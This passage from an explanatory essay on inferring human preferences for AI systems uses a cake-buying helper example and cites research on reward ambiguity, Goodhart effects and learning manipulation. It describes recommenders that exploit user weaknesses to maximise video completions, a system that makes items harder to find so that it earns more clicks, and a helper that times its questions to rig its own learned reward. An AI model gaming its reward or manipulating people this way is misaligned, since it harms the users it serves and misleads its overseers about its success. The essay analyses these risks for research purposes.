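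Armstrong and Mindermann applied this result to people by treating someone's behaviour as a faulty signal of what they want. For Ruth, the largest possible regret is 10, so the limit is 5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a program can move between two states but has no information about which one is valuable. Its best worst-case strategy is to alternate between them, which loses half the value.

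This limit applies to the worst case, and a helper with some evidence can do better on average. If p is the probability that Ruth is fond, the expected value of n cakes is pn − (1 − p)n, or (2p − 1)n. Ten cakes have an expected value of 8 when p is 0.9 and only 0.2 when p is 0.51, but they are the best choice in both cases. A helper that maximises expected value will therefore go to an extreme on slight evidence, even though it is almost as likely to harm her as to please her.

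### When circumstances change

A program doesn't always need to know exactly what someone wants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when the program uses it. They found that this is often true when the program acts in the environment where it learned and has the right model of how the person plans.

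Even a small change in the environment can remove this guarantee. Suppose a vending machine gives Ruth a cake half the time and an apple the other half. Whether she uses it depends on the average value of the two. If the average is 2, the cake might be worth 4 and the apple 0, or the other way round. If the helper then makes the machine always give cakes, using it is worth either 4 or 0 to her. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, many kinds of data put no limit on the inferred value of an action once its effects have changed.

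A roughly right interpretation can also do harm if a helper pursues it too far. Perhaps Ruth's first two cakes are worth +1 each, but every further one makes her feel sick and is worth −1. A helper that thinks she is fond of cake will do well at first. The total value rises to 2, then falls to 0 at four cakes and −6 at ten. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the true value often rises and then falls in simulations when a program pursues an imperfect measure of the true goal, and proposes stopping early. That would help Ruth, but to know when to stop, the helper needs some idea of how wrong its interpretation might be.

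Researchers can miss such problems if they test an inferred reward only on the program trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues trained new programs from scratch on inferred rewards, and the training sometimes failed.

### Knowing what tempts people

Gorman and Armstrong argue that partial knowledge of what people want and how they go wrong can be dangerous. Programmers will probably give a program its assumptions about people a few at a time and see what happens. Meanwhile, the program may get good at predicting and influencing people before it can identify what is good for them.

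They illustrate this with a simulated system that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Some features of a video, such as its story, affect how much she enjoys it, while others, such as cliffhangers, just keep her watching. The system scores a point whenever she watches to the end, and both kinds of feature make that more likely. But only the features she enjoys benefit her, and a mediocre video leaves her worse off than if she had done something else.

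A system that had information about users' tastes and weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4. One that chose the video they would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, with an average value of about +3. A system that started with information only about people's weaknesses did the most harm at first, while one that started with only their tastes did less harm but got worse as it learned their weaknesses.

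These figures depend on the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they don't show how much harm real systems do. The harmful systems also weren't misinterpreting anyone, since their goal was to get people to finish videos. But designers could easily give a system that goal if they took finishing a video as a sign of enjoying it. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment with real users, some of whom clicked links because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system rewarded for those clicks as signs of interest could score higher by making things harder to find.

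They conclude that a program should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then working out their values from their behaviour. This is hard to do if the program has only people's behaviour to learn from.

### More evidence

The helper could find out more about Ruth before it buys ten cakes. If she takes a longer way home to avoid the baker's, she is probably impulsive. If she would queue for an hour in the rain for a cake, she is probably fond of cake. Skalse and colleagues show that combining data sources can reduce ambiguity when each leaves different questions open, and they suggest observing people in several environments. For example, the helper could watch Ruth choose between a cake and an apple in a cafe.

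This should settle most disagreements between serious interpretations. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if we know what a person would do in every situation, and someone determined to call Ruth fond could say that she avoids the baker's on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could tell whether Alice, their poker player, wants Bob's money or his affection, for example by seeing how she plays when she knows his cards. They add that we would be relying on a huge number of assumptions about people. So more evidence is useful to a helper that starts with sensible assumptions, but it can't replace those assumptions.

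### Asking Ruth

The helper could also ask Ruth whether she wants more cakes. If she says, "Please stop buying them," that is good evidence that she is impulsive, though she may only want to seem disciplined. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't say what they really want, and give the example of Netflix, which once relied on customers' ratings of films but found that what people watched was more useful for its business. If someone gives documentaries five stars and watches game shows every night, her ratings may misreport her tastes, or she may be failing to act on them. Asking gives the company more evidence, but the company still has to interpret it.

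If the helper acts on what it has learned about Ruth's wants while it is still learning them, it may also manipulate its own learning, as Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Suppose the helper scores itself by whatever values it ends up ascribing to Ruth. If she says she loves cake, it can score 10 by supplying ten cakes. If she says she wishes she could resist cake, the best possible score is 0. When each answer is equally likely, asking her gives an expected score of 5. But if the helper waits until she is hungry and certain to say she loves cake, its expected score is 10.

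Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the program can't steer it towards values that are easier to satisfy. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the program learns someone's values by learning facts about the world. An uninfluenceable helper would treat Ruth's answer as evidence about something already true of her. If nothing about her settles whether she is fond or impulsive, the helper has no such fact to learn. Its designers could tell it to find out what she would say on a calm morning after a good breakfast, but their choice of conditions would partly determine the answer.

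A helper might even change what Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They propose that an action overrides someone's values if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values badly. The definition is reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing Ruth's values.

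### Three cautious helpers

A cautious helper could stick to things that are good on both interpretations, such as mending Ruth's bicycle. It still has to decide how many cakes to buy, and there are several ways to be cautious about that:

- **Change nothing.** The helper supplies one cake, as before. Ruth is no worse off than she was, but if she is fond, its regret is 9.
- **Make the worst outcome as good as possible.** It supplies none, because any cake would be bad for her if she is impulsive. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes a training method based on this rule.
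- **Make the largest regret as small as possible.** It supplies five.

The last two rules also depend on numbers that we can't infer from Ruth's behaviour. Suppose we add 10 to the value of every outcome on the impulsive interpretation, so that n cakes are worth 10 − n. The outcomes stay in the same order, so this changes nothing about what she wants or does. But a helper that cares about the worst outcome will now supply five cakes instead of none. Similarly, if we double the value of every cake on the fond interpretation, a helper that wants to limit its regret will supply seven instead of five.

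*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* deals with the second problem by measuring regret as a proportion of the value at stake. By that measure, five cakes are best whatever units we use. But this makes losing all the pleasure of cake as bad as suffering all the harm, even if the pleasure is slight and the harm is serious, and someone has to judge whether that is right.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a different precaution, choosing at random among options that score well instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This can work when good options greatly outnumber those with misleadingly high scores. It wouldn't help with the cakes, because if Ruth is impulsive, the fond interpretation ranks all the options in the wrong order.

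### If there is no fact about what she wants

If no fact makes either interpretation correct, a helper that brings ten cakes hasn't made a factual mistake. It loses 10 only when judged by the impulsive interpretation, and nothing makes that interpretation the right measure of what Ruth really wants.

But she has still eaten ten cakes. The helper's designers can't justify this by saying that she wanted them, since that is no more true than the opposite. They need another reason, such as her health or her right to decide what she eats. The choice between the interpretations is then ethical, and it matters to Ruth just as much.

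Quine, Davidson, Lewis, Dennett and Fodor did not discuss this example, so what follows is inferred from their views about interpretation.

In passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine wrote that translation manuals are better or worse, not simply right or wrong, depending on how well people can converse and negotiate with them. He could say the same about the helper's interpretation of Ruth, and reject it if it led to arguments about the shopping. But Ruth eats all the cakes without complaint. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains that, for Quine, a translation is correct if it fits all observable behaviour. If he took the same view of desires, he would have to say there was nothing more to discover about Ruth, and leave the decision to ethics.

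Davidson could object that the helper took a number for Ruth's desires without the account of her planning that goes with it, like a temperature without its scale. He could also appeal to the principle of charity, which he applied to desires as well as beliefs (Myers 2020, *Finding Value in Davidson*). Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* explains that, on his view, we can understand other people only by fitting their values to our own to some degree. Most interpreters would assume that Ruth enjoys one cake and would feel sick after ten, which is more sensible than either of the simple interpretations. But charity is least reliable when Ruth is unlike the interpreter, which is when a helper most needs to interpret her correctly.

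Lewis could doubt that the two interpretations fit the facts equally well, because he counted facts about the brain as well as behaviour. If they did, he could treat her like his compulsive thief and credit her only with the desires that both interpretations ascribe to her. The helper could then mend her bicycle, but it couldn't appeal to her desires to justify buying either ten cakes or none. Williams (2007) considers Lewis's preference for natural contents the best reply an interpretationist can give to rival interpretations of words, but it wouldn't help here, because liking cake is no more natural a content than disliking it.

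Dennett thought the choice between equally predictive interpretations depends on the observer's practical purposes, and he could count helping someone among them. In his examples, though, people who bet on the wrong pattern lose their own money, whereas a helper's mistakes harm Ruth. Suppose a friend has to decide whether to stay with Ella on the night when Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown and Jones have been right equally often, the friend should stay, because an unnecessary visit does little harm. Dennett could agree without accepting that Brown is right about what Ella really believes.

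A realist like Fodor could say that the helper doesn't know enough about Ruth, and should try to find out what is in her head before it buys any more cakes. If she turned out to be impulsive, he could say that a helper that brought her ten cakes was wrong about what she wanted. But finding a strong desire for cake wouldn't settle whether the helper should satisfy it. Dan, for example, has a strong desire for cigarettes and is paying £200 to get rid of it.
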